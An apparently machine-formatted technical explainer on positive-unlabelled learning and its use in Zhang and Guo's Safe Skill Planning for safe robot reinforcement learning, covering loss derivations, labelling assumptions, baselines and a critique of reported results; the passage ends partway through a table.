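# Positive-unlabelled learning for predicting risky actions from demonstrations

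## Learning a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a two-class classifier from some examples known to belong to one class, called the positive class, and others whose class nobody has recorded. Medical records have this form because they list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, but rarely the ones a patient doesn't have. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, trace the term to the early 2000s. Robotics researchers have since used the method to predict which actions are likely to end in an accident.

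A log of a robot's past runs records, for each time step, a state (a description of the robot and its surroundings) and an action (the command the robot carried out). The states and actions of one run, in order, form a trajectory, and the rule that picks an action for each state is a policy. Some logs also record a cost, a number that stays at zero until a safety violation such as a fall or a collision. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or an already trained policy produced for another system to learn from. An engineer would like to use such logs to train a risk predictor, a model that takes a state and an action, or a short sequence of actions, and gives the probability of a safety violation. Ordinary supervised learning would work if someone had labelled every action in the log as safe or unsafe, but usually nobody has done so.

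### Two arrangements of the labels

In the first arrangement, the labelled examples are unsafe decisions. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, use demonstrations that contain a small number of real violations. They label a decision positive if a violation followed within a fixed number of steps. They leave every other decision unlabelled rather than calling it safe, because a decision that causes no immediate violation can still bring the robot very close to one. The hidden positives are risky decisions that did not lead to a violation in that run.

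In the second arrangement, the labelled examples are the safe ones. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) have an expert show a robot how to reach a target without passing close to or over some cups. The demonstrations contain no violations and no record of what the expert was avoiding. Peng and Billard treat every demonstrated state as safe, then train a policy on the task's reward and use it to generate new trajectories. A trajectory that gets a higher reward than the expert's probably violated a constraint somewhere, but nobody knows at which state, so all of its states go into the unlabelled set.

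"Positive" therefore means only "the labelled class". A high score indicates an unsafe decision in Zhang and Guo's system and a safe one in Peng and Billard's. The class prior π, the share of the positive class in the population, is likewise the share of unsafe decisions in the first case and of safe ones in the second.

Positives alone give PU learning nothing to work with. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything makes no mistakes on a set of positives, and no amount of further positives will move it off that answer. All the information about the other class comes from the unlabelled set, so that set has to contain some of the other class. An engineer who has a folder of safe demonstrations, and who uses more safe demonstrations from the same careful expert as the "unlabelled" half, has no unsafe behaviour anywhere in the data. (One-class methods do try to learn the outline of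 the positive class without any unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis treat them as a separate field.)

### Why unlabelled does not mean negative

Bekker and Davis point out that an unlabelled example may be either negative or a positive that the labelling process missed. Training a classifier as usual, with every unlabelled example treated as negative, therefore mislabels any missed positives. Suppose a log holds 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are dangerous, and only 50 of those are labelled. Treating the other 950 as safe would mislabel half of the dangerous decisions.

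Under favourable conditions the damage takes a simple form. If every dangerous decision had the same chance $c$ of getting its label (one half in this log), then

$$\Pr(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c \, \Pr(\text{positive} \mid x).$$

A well-fitted classifier trained on the naive labels ranks decisions in the right order but multiplies every probability by $c$. A decision with a true risk of 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.4, which falls below an alarm threshold of 0.5. This matters little if a planner only picks the least risky of several options, but a lot if it compares the risk with a fixed limit. A large neural network can also memorise the 50 wrong labels individually, which makes the ranking unreliable too.

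A version of the same mistake occurs in imitation learning. A common method trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learning agent's, with the agent's behaviour as the negative class. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that as the agent improves, some of its attempts succeed, and the classifier can then tell these from the expert's only by using irrelevant features of the scene. They instead treat the agent's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

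### Deriving the loss

Write $x$ for an example (here a state paired with an action) and $g(x)$ for the classifier's score, which should be high for positives. The loss $\ell(g(x), +1)$ measures how badly the score fits if the right answer is "positive", and $\ell(g(x), -1)$ does the same for "negative". With full labels, training would minimise the average loss over the population, which splits by class:

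$$R(g) = \pi R_p^+(g) + (1-\pi) R_n^-(g).$$

The subscript indicates which data the loss is averaged over, and the superscript indicates the target label. $R_p^+$ is the mean loss on positives with the target "positive", and $R_n^-$ is the mean loss on negatives with the target "negative". $R_n^-$ cannot be computed directly because there are no known negatives to average over.

What makes progress possible is that the unlabelled data are a mixture in known proportions: unlabelled = π × positive + (1 − π) × negative. In terms of probability densities,

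$$p(x) = \pi p_p(x) + (1-\pi) p_n(x).$$

An identity between densities carries over to the average of any function of $x$, including the loss against the target "negative":

$$R_u^-(g) = \pi R_p^-(g) + (1-\pi) R_n^-(g).$$

The odd-looking quantity is $R_p^-$, the mean loss on known positives when one scores them as if they were negatives. Anyone with labelled positives can compute it. Moving it to the other side gives the missing term without a single negative example:

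$$(1-\pi) R_n^-(g) = R_u^-(g) - \pi R_p^-(g).$$

Substituting this into the first equation yields the PU loss:

$$R_{pu}(g) = \pi R_p^+(g) - \pi R_p^-(g) + R_u^-(g).$$

The rightmost term takes the naive approach of counting every unlabelled example as negative. This wrongly penalises the classifier for recognising the hidden positives, so the middle term subtracts that penalty, using the labelled positives to estimate its size. In practice, each mean is estimated by an average over the available sample. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true loss over repeated samples, provided that π is correct and the labelled positives are a fair sample of all positives.

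The formula was developed in two stages. *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) derived a two-term version, $2\pi R_p^+ + R_u^- - \pi$, which amounts to ordinary classification of positives against unlabelled data with different weights on the two sets. It matches the three-term loss only if $\ell(g,+1) + \ell(g,-1) = 1$ for every score, and no convex loss meets this condition. With the hinge loss, the convex loss used in support vector machines, a superfluous penalty remains and grows with π. On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, at π = 0.9, the hinge loss gave an error rate of 9.86%, about the same as always answering "positive". A non-convex loss that meets the condition gave 2.68%. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removed the bias for suitable convex losses by applying different loss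 functions to the positive and the unlabelled examples. The logistic loss, a standard choice for neural classifiers, is one of these.

The negative-class part of the risk can be estimated without labelled negatives with surprisingly little loss of precision. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) compare how fast the sampling error in this part shrinks. With $n_p$ positives and $n_u$ unlabelled examples, it scales as $\pi/\sqrt{n_p} + 1/\sqrt{n_u}$. With $n_n$ labelled negatives, it scales as $(1-\pi)/\sqrt{n_n}$. For 25 recorded violations, 10,000 unlabelled decisions and π = 0.05, the PU rate is 0.02. Matching that would take roughly 2,250 confirmed-safe decisions. The comparison ignores constant factors, takes π as known and requires a model of limited flexibility, so it is encouraging for robot logs but does not predict actual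 performance.

### When the estimate falls below zero

Limited flexibility is the condition that neural networks break. Suppose that at some point in training the mean loss against the target "negative" is 0.30 on the unlabelled data and 1.50 on the labelled positives. With π = 0.10, the negative-class part is

$$0.30 - 0.10 \times 1.50 = 0.15,$$

or about 0.17 per negative example once one divides by 0.90. With π = 0.25, the same classifier on the same data gives

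$$0.30 - 0.25 \times 1.50 = -0.075.$$

These losses are never negative for any single example, so a real average loss cannot be −0.075. If the two averages were exact, 0.25 would have to be too high a value for π, because any value above 0.20 gives a negative number here.

However, the averages come from a finite training set, and overfitting can make the total negative even when π is correct. With the logistic loss, $\ell(g,+1) - \ell(g,-1) = -g$, so the two terms on labelled data reduce to $-\pi$ times the mean score of the labelled positives. A network with enough parameters to memorise those positives can raise their scores without limit while keeping the scores of all unlabelled examples low. The total then tends to minus infinity. The hidden positives in the unlabelled set also get low scores, although a risk predictor should give them high ones.

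Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under the part that misbehaves:

$$\tilde{R}_{pu}(g) = \pi R_p^+(g) + \max\{0,\; R_u^-(g) - \pi R_p^-(g)\}.$$

This is the non-negative PU loss. In the example with π = 0.25, it replaces −0.075 with 0, so lowering the negative-class part any further does not reduce the loss. Their training procedure works on small batches, where the estimate of this part can fall below zero by chance, so it allows a tolerance β. If a batch's estimate falls below −β, the procedure takes a step that raises it.

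They tested the floor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class, 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. For comparison, they trained the same small network on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives. With the unbiased loss, the training loss fell below zero, and the test loss was at first lower than the fully labelled network's but ended up higher. The network trained with the floor finished with the lowest test loss. It beat the fully labelled network partly because that network had only 50 negatives to learn from, but its comparison with the unbiased loss isolates the floor's effect because both runs used the same data and network.

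Because the floor can only raise the estimate, it biases the new loss upward. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as both data sets grow, as long as the classifier's true loss on negatives stays above zero. The floor also does not correct for a wrong π. If the true π in the example above is 0.10, the estimate should be 0.15, but the floored estimate at π = 0.25 is 0. Estimating π is a separate and harder problem.

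Rare positives cause a further difficulty, which matters wherever violations are the positive class. The first term of the loss is multiplied by π, so when π is 0.01, failing to recognise the labelled violations adds almost nothing to the loss, and the unlabelled data dominate. To address this, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, build the non-negative loss on the focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the classifier gets wrong than to those it already gets right.

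### How the positives got their labels

The refund term in the PU loss uses labelled positives to stand in for hidden ones. That works if the two groups look alike, and the usual way to guarantee it is to assume that labelled examples are selected completely at random (SCAR). Bekker and Davis define this through the propensity score $e(x)$, the probability that a positive example $x$ gets a label. SCAR holds when the propensity is the same for every positive:

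$$e(x) = \Pr(\text{labelled} \mid x, \text{positive}) = c.$$

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it as the most widely used and most restrictive assumption available.

SCAR is a demanding assumption for risk data. If the positives are recorded violations, it requires the decisions that led to a crash to be typical of all dangerous decisions, including near misses. But more blatantly dangerous decisions are probably more likely to cause a crash and therefore to be labelled. If the positives are safe demonstrations, SCAR requires the expert and the learning policy to have similar distributions over the safe region. Peng and Billard consider this unrealistic outside particular environments and choose a method that does not assume SCAR.

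A second assumption, about where the unlabelled set comes from, is easier to get wrong because the data files look the same either way. In the two-sample setting, which Bekker and Davis call "case-control", the positives are a sample from the positive class and the unlabelled set is an independent sample from the whole population. The derivation above relies on this. In the one-sample setting, which they call "single-training-set", there is a single pool, and the unlabelled set is what remains after some of the positives are labelled and removed. A log from which an engineer has removed the recorded violations is one-sample data. Demonstrations compared with separately generated policy trajectories are closer to two-sample data, although the policy's trajectories define their own population, with its own π.

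The difference matters because removing labelled positives thins out the positives in the remainder. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the share that is left as

$$\bar{\pi} = \frac{(1-c)\pi}{1-c\pi}.$$

In the log of 1,000 decisions, with π = 0.10 and $c$ = 0.5, 50 of the 950 leftover decisions are dangerous, or 5.3%. Subtracting the positive-class loss as if that share were still 10% removes too much. The classifier from the worked example has a mean loss against "negative" of 1.50 on positives and about 0.17 on negatives. Its mean loss on the 950 leftover decisions is 0.237 instead of 0.30, so the negative-class part is estimated as 0.087 instead of the correct 0.15.

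Wang and colleagues show that two-sample methods recover the correct loss on one-sample data if the labelled positives are put back into the unlabelled set when computing the unlabelled term. In their experiments, this correction raised the accuracy of the unbiased PU loss from 66.2% to 77.2% on one of their two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Without it, two-sample methods on one-sample data got worse as the number of labelled positives increased.

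### Three families of method

The losses derived above belong to the reweighting family, which uses all the data and adjusts how much each example counts. An older, cruder version treats the unlabelled examples as noisy negatives and sets a higher penalty for misclassifying a labelled positive. Methods in this family depend on SCAR, and the more exact ones also need a value for π.

Another approach first identifies reliable negatives, the unlabelled examples that are almost certainly negative, and then trains an ordinary classifier on those and the positives. One early technique hides some of the labelled positives, called "spies", in the unlabelled set. A first classifier scores everything, and any unlabelled example that scores below all the spies counts as a reliable negative. Peng and Billard instead compute the average distance from each unlabelled state to its nearest demonstrated states,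 and treat the state as forbidden if this average exceeds a threshold. Such methods can drop the SCAR assumption, but they rely on the classes being cleanly separated and on nearby examples tending to share a class. They also need enough positives to identify negatives reliably, a limitation that Zavitsanos and Paliouras stress for imbalanced data, and a handful of violations is too few for a reliable set of spies.

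Methods in the third family treat the labelled positives as a biased sample and model the bias. They usually assume that examples are selected at random (SAR), which lets the propensity $e(x)$ vary with the features of the example. If $e(x)$ is known, each labelled positive can count $1/e(x)$ times in the positive part of the loss. Suppose a robot's log captures 80% of the decisions that lead to hard collisions and 20% of those that lead to light scrapes. A recorded hard collision then counts 1.25 times and a recorded scrape five times, which restores the balance between them. *PUe* (2026) applies a normalised form of these weights, taken from causal inference methods for correcting selection bias. Where nobody understands the labelling process, the data alone do not determine $e(x)$, so estimating it requires further assumptions.

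Bekker and Davis offer a rule of thumb for choosing a method. When the classes are far apart, picking reliable negatives is safer because it tolerates departures from SCAR. When they are close together and SCAR is plausible, reweighting is likely to do better. Risk prediction often fits neither case, because a near miss and a crash can differ by a few centimetres and the labels are far from random. Published rankings don't settle the choice either. Wang and colleagues ran seventeen algorithms on four data sets and found no overall winner, and some of the early, simple methods did well. *PUe* trailed the corrected unbiased loss on CIFAR-10 (77.9% to 85.9% on the easier version), but the benchmark's one-sample setting gives every positive the same chance of a label, so there was no labelling bias for its weights to correct.

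## Safe Skill Planning: a risk predictor trained on rare violations

A robot that learns by reinforcement learning tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. At the start it does not know which actions make it fall, so it falls often while learning to avoid them. Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning aims to reduce the number of falls by training a risk predictor on demonstrations beforehand, then using it to screen every decision the robot makes while learning. The system appeared in a preprint in May 2025, and a revised version followed in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

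The positive class here is the unsafe one. An episode (one run of the robot) ends at the first safety violation.

### Which decisions count as positive

Each decision is a skill, a sequence of H = 10 actions that a learned model compresses into a vector $z$ of ten numbers. The examples for PU learning are pairs $(s, z)$ of a state and a skill. Zhang and Guo label a pair positive if a violation follows within the next ten steps of the recorded run, and leave every other pair unlabelled. A 300-step run that ends in a fall contributes ten positives and 290 unlabelled pairs, while a run without a fall contributes only unlabelled pairs.

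Safe Skill Planning gives two reasons for not treating the unlabelled decisions as safe. The first is that some of them are near misses. The second is that demonstrations contain very few violations, because recordings are finite and a ten-step window is short. If a decision causes a fall at step 11, or just after the recording stops, it gets no label.

The number of hidden positives depends on what "unsafe" means. Zhang and Guo model the robot's world as deterministic, so the same ten actions from the same state always have the same outcome. If "unsafe" meant only that the recorded actions lead to a fall within ten steps, almost every decision in the log could be labelled from what happened next, and there would be little need for PU learning. More than a few positives can be hidden only if "unsafe" has a broader meaning.

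Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) offer one such meaning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop even if it brakes at once. They also assume that a violation always follows within some fixed number of steps. If ten steps are enough for these robots, a robot falls within the labelling window after every irrecoverable state in the log, so the rule already catches all of these states unless the recording ends first.

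The hidden positives, then, are decisions that could have led to a fall but didn't because the demonstrator's later actions were good enough. A beginner in the same position might well have fallen. The journal version seems to allude to this when it warns that a state that looked safe in a demonstration may still lead to a violation when the new agent is in control. But it does not specify whose later actions the predicted risk refers to, and the true share of positives depends on that.

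The SCAR assumption is unlikely to hold here, because the labelled positives all come from the last ten steps before a fall, when the robot may already be tipping over.

### Compressing ten actions into a skill

The skill model comes from Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. It has three networks:

- The encoder turns a sequence of ten actions into a Gaussian distribution over $z$.
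- The decoder turns a value of $z$ back into ten actions.
- The skill prior looks only at the current state and gives a Gaussian distribution over the skills that are plausible there.

(The skill prior has nothing to do with the class prior π.)

Training takes ten-step windows from the demonstrations and minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \mathbf{a}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \mathbf{a}) \,\|\, p(z \mid s)\big).$$

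Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the action sequence, $q(z \mid \mathbf{a})$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(z \mid s)$ is the skill prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term trains the decoder to reproduce the original actions. The second, weighted by β, keeps the space of skills compact. The third trains the skill prior to match more closely the skills the demonstrator used in each state.

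Pertsch and colleagues designed the prior to speed up learning. For example, a robot already holding a kettle by the handle should try lifting it before trying to sweep. They chose the direction of the third term so that the prior covers all the skills seen in a given situation. A skill drawn from the prior is therefore plausible in that state, but often not the one the demonstrator used.

This matters because of how Zhang and Guo build the training pairs. They draw $z$ from the skill prior for every state in the demonstrations, even when the ten actions that followed are available to encode. The encoder takes ten actions as input, but a run stops when the robot falls, so a state three steps before the fall has only three actions left. Nearly all the positives have too few actions to encode.

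Treating all the pairs alike has a real advantage. If the positives had skills from the prior and the unlabelled pairs had skills from the encoder, the classifier could separate the two sets by that difference alone. However, the price is high. Once the state is known, a draw from the prior carries no information about what happened next in the run. The densities of the two sets are

$$p(s, z \mid \text{labelled}) = p(s \mid \text{labelled})\, p(z \mid s), \qquad p(s, z \mid \text{unlabelled}) = p(s \mid \text{unlabelled})\, p(z \mid s).$$

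A classifier can only learn from the ratio of the two, and $p(z \mid s)$ cancels out of it. With unlimited data, the best predictor would assign the same risk to every skill in a given state. It could learn that a tilted robot is in danger, but not which skill is least dangerous.

The output of a network trained on finite data will vary somewhat with $z$, but this variation may not be helpful. Certain skills tend to occur in certain states, so the network may use the skill as a clue to the state. For example, the demonstrations might contain a skill for regaining balance, which the prior proposes mainly when the robot is stumbling. Some of those states precede falls, so the predictor could rate the recovery skill as dangerous even though it is the right thing to do. Zhang and Guo do not discuss this possibility. The size of the error would depend on how much the predictor later learns from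 skills the robot actually executes.

### Training the predictor

The risk predictor is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It outputs $P(s, z)$, the estimated probability that choosing skill $z$ in state $s$ leads to a violation. Training minimises the non-negative PU loss, with $-\log P(s, z)$ as the loss for the target "positive" and $-\log(1 - P(s, z))$ for the target "negative". The paper's general version of the PU loss has a slack ξ that lowers the floor from 0 to −ξ, but Zhang and Guo set ξ to 0, following Xu and Denil.

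Training runs for 20,000 updates on batches of 256 pairs, enough for about 50 passes through 100,000 demonstration pairs. This gives the network ample opportunity to memorise the few positives, so the floor is a sensible precaution.

The loss also needs a value for π, which Zhang and Guo write as λ. They cite two methods that can estimate it from positive and unlabelled data, but they don't report the value or say whether they used either method, so it could have come from an estimate, a search or a guess. In *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, Zhang and Guo (2024) use the same loss to pick out useful behaviour instead of dangerous behaviour, with an expert's skills as the positives and skills from easily collected random runs as the unlabelled set. There they call the constant a hyperparameter, which is a number the engineer chooses, but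 that doesn't establish how they set it for Safe Skill Planning.

The same number is uncertain for a second reason. The demonstrations are one-sample data, but the paper uses the two-sample loss and describes no correction. The resulting error is probably small because there are very few labelled positives.

### Choosing a skill before acting

When the robot has to decide, the system searches for a skill with low predicted risk. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique for minimising a function by repeated sampling:

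1. Start from the Gaussian distribution over skills that the current policy gives for this state.
2. Draw 512 skills and compute the predicted risk of each.
3. Keep the 64 with the lowest risk.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to those 64, with a separate mean and variance for each of the ten coordinates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until six rounds are complete, then draw one skill from the final distribution.

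The decoder turns this skill into ten actions, which the robot carries out unless a violation stops it first. Each decision requires 3,072 evaluations of a small network but covers ten time steps.

Reward affects the search only through its starting distribution, the policy, which has learned to prefer skills that lead to high reward. The procedure in the Zhang and Guo preprint starts from the skill prior instead, although the search is described in the accompanying text as starting from the policy. If it started from the skill prior, the system would choose the safest-looking of the demonstrator's habits, regardless of what the policy had learned about reward.

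The search can strongly override the policy. If predicted risk falls steadily along one direction in the space of skills, keeping the lowest-risk eighth of a Gaussian sample shifts its mean by about 1.65 standard deviations and shrinks its spread to about 43% of its previous value. Over six rounds, the mean shifts by roughly 2.9 of the policy's original standard deviations, a distance the policy itself would reach in only about one draw in 450.

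That is far from the skills the policy would normally try, and the predictor may have seen few examples there. A search for the lowest prediction also tends to find skills whose predicted risk is wrongly low. The predictor's errors therefore matter more than if it only scored skills the policy was likely to choose anyway.

### Updating the predictor during learning

The predictor keeps learning once the robot starts to act. Each time the robot carries out a skill $z$ from a state $s$, the system records the pair $(s, z)$. It also pairs each later state within the skill's ten steps with a skill drawn from the skill prior. If the skill ended in a violation, all of these pairs join the positive set. Otherwise, they join the unlabelled set. After each episode, the system updates the policy and updates the predictor by minimising the same PU loss on the enlarged sets.

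The system trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally gives a policy a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Zhang and Guo follow Pertsch and colleagues in replacing that bonus with a penalty for deviating from the skill prior, which keeps the policy close to what the demonstrator would do.

The pairs for skills that the robot actually executed link a particular choice to its consequence, which the demonstrations could not do, but they make up only a small part of the data. A million online steps yield about a million pairs, of which some 100,000 contain an executed skill. Once the 100,000 pairs from the demonstrations are added, the predictor can learn which skill is safer in a given state from only about one pair in eleven.

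The online and offline rules can label the same states differently, although Zhang and Guo describe them as similar. Suppose one skill runs safely from step 0 to step 9, and the next begins at step 10 and ends in a fall at step 12. The offline rule would label the ten states from step 3 to step 12 as positive. The online rule applies only to the current skill, so it would label steps 10 to 12 as positive and leave steps 3 to 9 in the unlabelled set. If falls were equally likely at every step of a skill, the online rule would yield 5.5 positives per fall on average, compared with ten offline.

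PU learning tolerates positives in the unlabelled set, so this does not invalidate the method. But it means that labelled positives from the online phase come from even closer to the fall than those from the demonstrations, which worsens the problem with SCAR. The share of positives left unlabelled also changes as online data accumulate, in addition to any change in how often the robot gets into danger.

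### The robots and the rival methods

Zhang and Guo tested the system in a physics simulator on four robots: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the Humanoid. The environments come from Thomas and colleagues. They reward forward movement but omit the usual bonus for staying upright, so that the reward does not already encode safety. A violation is a fall or, for Cheetah, the head touching the ground.

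The demonstrations consist of 100,000 time steps from an agent that had trained for 10 million steps. Safe Skill Planning and three baselines that handle risk in different ways then each trained online for 1 million steps.

SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation) comes from the same paper by Thomas and colleagues as the environments. It needs no demonstrations. It learns several models of how the robot moves, imagines short runs of ten steps, and attaches a large penalty $C$ to any imagined violation. Their theory requires

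$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step, γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future at each step, and $H^*$ is the longest delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With a penalty of this size, no amount of reward collected on the way to a fall can make the fall worthwhile. An engineer does have to write down in advance which states count as violations, so that the method can recognise them in imagined runs.

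Recovery RL comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. It trains one policy for the task and another that only tries to get out of danger. A safety critic, which is a network that estimates future risk, decides which of them controls the robot. Where $c_t$ is 1 if the state at time $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

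This is another way to handle decisions whose consequences come late. Each state's estimated risk includes part of the next state's risk, so a violation affects estimates many steps back. The method needs no ten-step cutoff or unlabelled class. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, for instance, a certain violation 20 steps ahead counts as a risk of 0.12.

The critic needs violations to learn from, and Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend a varied collection of them. For their tests, they deliberately steered simulated robots into obstacles. In one navigation task, 455 of the 8,000 offline transitions contained a violation, and in a maze 1,163 of 10,000 did. Zhang and Guo do not report how many violations their demonstrations contain, but there are probably far fewer, because the demonstrations come from a well-trained agent. If Recovery RL got the same demonstrations, as seems to be the case,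 its critic probably had few violations to learn from.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced CPQ, a method for learning entirely from a fixed data set. CPQ raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the data, then ignores the future reward of any action whose estimated cost exceeds a limit. The limit applies to the average total cost per episode, whereas in Zhang and Guo's tests a single violation ends the episode.

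In those tests, CPQ trained on the demonstrations first and then continued online. It started with a higher reward than the others, but its reward soon stalled at a very low level. Zhang and Guo attribute this to CPQ having learned its policy from the demonstrations. Another likely cause is that CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, which is reasonable when an agent can't test them but discourages the exploration that online learning depends on. The result is therefore weak evidence about how CPQ performs in the offline setting that Xu and colleagues designed it for.

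### Reward per violation

Zhang and Guo compare the methods by a single ratio, the average reward per time step divided by the total number of violations during online training. A higher ratio is better. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over five runs, multiplied by 1,000.

| Robot | Safe Skill Planning | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
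| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

Safe Skill Planning has the highest mean on three robots and comes second to SMBPO on Ant. On Humanoid it leads Recovery RL by 0.01, which is effectively a tie.

The other two leads could be due to chance. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two means is $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/5}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two standard deviations. The lead over SMBPO on Cheetah is 26.7 with a standard error of about 21, and the lead over Recovery RL on Hopper is 1.8 with a standard error of about 1.2. Both are below the usual threshold of roughly two standard errors. Some of the other gaps are clearer, such as those with CPQ on Cheetah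 and with SMBPO on Hopper, which are about three standard errors.

The number of runs is also uncertain. The preprint by Zhang and Guo reports the same sixteen means to two decimal places, but describes them as averages over three runs. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed some of the means, so one version probably states the wrong number. If the correct number is three, the standard errors are about 29% larger than those above.

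The ratio can also mislead, because overly cautious behaviour can score well on it. An agent that earns 2 units of reward per step with 100 violations gets a ratio of 0.02, while one that earns 0.5 units with 20 violations gets a higher ratio of 0.025, though it has hardly learned the task.

Something like this seems to have happened on Ant, where SMBPO has the best ratio but, according to Zhang and Guo, failed to learn a good policy. In their plots of reward against violations, Safe Skill Planning does better than Recovery RL on all four robots and better than SMBPO on all except Ant. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a similar ratio, of completed tasks to violations, but also published the two counts separately.

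When Zhang and Guo plot reward and violations separately, the method's advantage is mostly in reward. On Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, they describe its number of violations as comparable to that of the next-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest violations but hardly learned the tasks. On Cheetah, its reward was also comparable. On Hopper and Humanoid, the robot learned faster, which is useful, but it fell about as often.

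The baselines' rankings also vary between papers. Thomas and colleagues found that SMBPO matched or beat several model-free methods, including Recovery RL, with a fraction of the violations. In Zhang and Guo's table, Recovery RL roughly ties with SMBPO on Cheetah and Humanoid and has the higher mean on Hopper. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) ran SMBPO on the same four robots for the same number of steps and reported high rewards with few violations on all of them, including Ant. Differences in tuning or in the random starting points could explain this variation, but whatever the cause, it makes a modest lead over a baseline in one paper weak evidence.

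The source of the demonstrations also raises a question about whether the comparison with SMBPO is fair. They came from an SMBPO agent trained for 10 million steps, ten times the online budget of any method in the test. Safe Skill Planning therefore starts with data from a highly trained agent, while SMBPO starts with none. The totals also exclude violations from that agent's training. This would be fair if a company already had such an agent, or if a human expert could supply the demonstrations. An engineer who had to train the demonstrator first would need to count its violations too.

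### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Zhang and Guo ran two, both on Ant and Hopper only. In the first, the robot draws 512 skills from the policy and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, without repeated rounds of selection. In the second, there is no risk predictor, and the robot follows the policy. Both versions keep the skill model. On both robots, the full system did best, the version with one round of selection came second, and the version without a predictor was well behind.

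The second comparison is better evidence for the predictor because a single round of selection changes little about the robot's behaviour except to make it prefer skills with lower predicted risk. If the predictor had learned nothing about skills, choosing by its scores would be no better than choosing at random. The large gap suggests that the predictor learns to distinguish between skills in the same state, presumably from those the robot executes online. The gap also shows that good skills from an experienced demonstrator cannot fully explain the system's performance.

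The reason six rounds beat one is less clear. In the simple case above, where predicted risk falls steadily in one direction, the best of 512 draws already lies about 3.0 standard deviations from the policy's mean, slightly further than six rounds would go. Repeated rounds find a lower predicted risk when the minimum lies at a particular point in the ten-dimensional space, which a single batch of draws is unlikely to hit. But they also end with a narrow distribution, so the robot acts far less randomly than it would by following the policy, and steadier movement may lead to fewer falls regardless of the predicted risk. A version that always executed the policy's average skill would help separate the two effects.

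Neither ablation tests PU learning. Testing it would require training the predictor as an ordinary classifier, with every unlabelled pair treated as safe and everything else kept the same. Zhang and Guo do not report this comparison. The difference could be small, because under SCAR ordinary training shrinks all the risks by the same factor, which preserves their order, and the search uses only that order.

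PU learning could still help in practice because it pushes the network less strongly to memorise individual near misses as safe, and memorising them would distort the order. SCAR probably fails here. If it does, ordinary training can get the order wrong even with unlimited data, but the PU loss loses its guarantee too. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

The 2022 paper already contains something close to the missing comparison. Zhang and Guo's earlier risk predictor learns to distinguish state-action pairs that led to a violation from pairs drawn at random from all the data. It also avoids labelling anything as safe, but does not use the PU loss. If $F$ is the classifier's output, the risk is $F/(1 - F)$, and the method limits $F$ to at most 0.5 so that the risk stays a valid probability. The system ended an episode when the risk exceeded 0.9, and subtracted a penalty proportional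 to the risk from the reward. It did slightly worse than SMBPO on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid. The journal version of Safe Skill Planning discusses this method as related work but does not use it as a baseline.

### Less demonstration data

The journal version adds an experiment to those in the preprint. Zhang and Guo repeated the Ant and Hopper tests with only part of the demonstrations and again measured the ratio of reward to violations.

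| Share of the demonstrations | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
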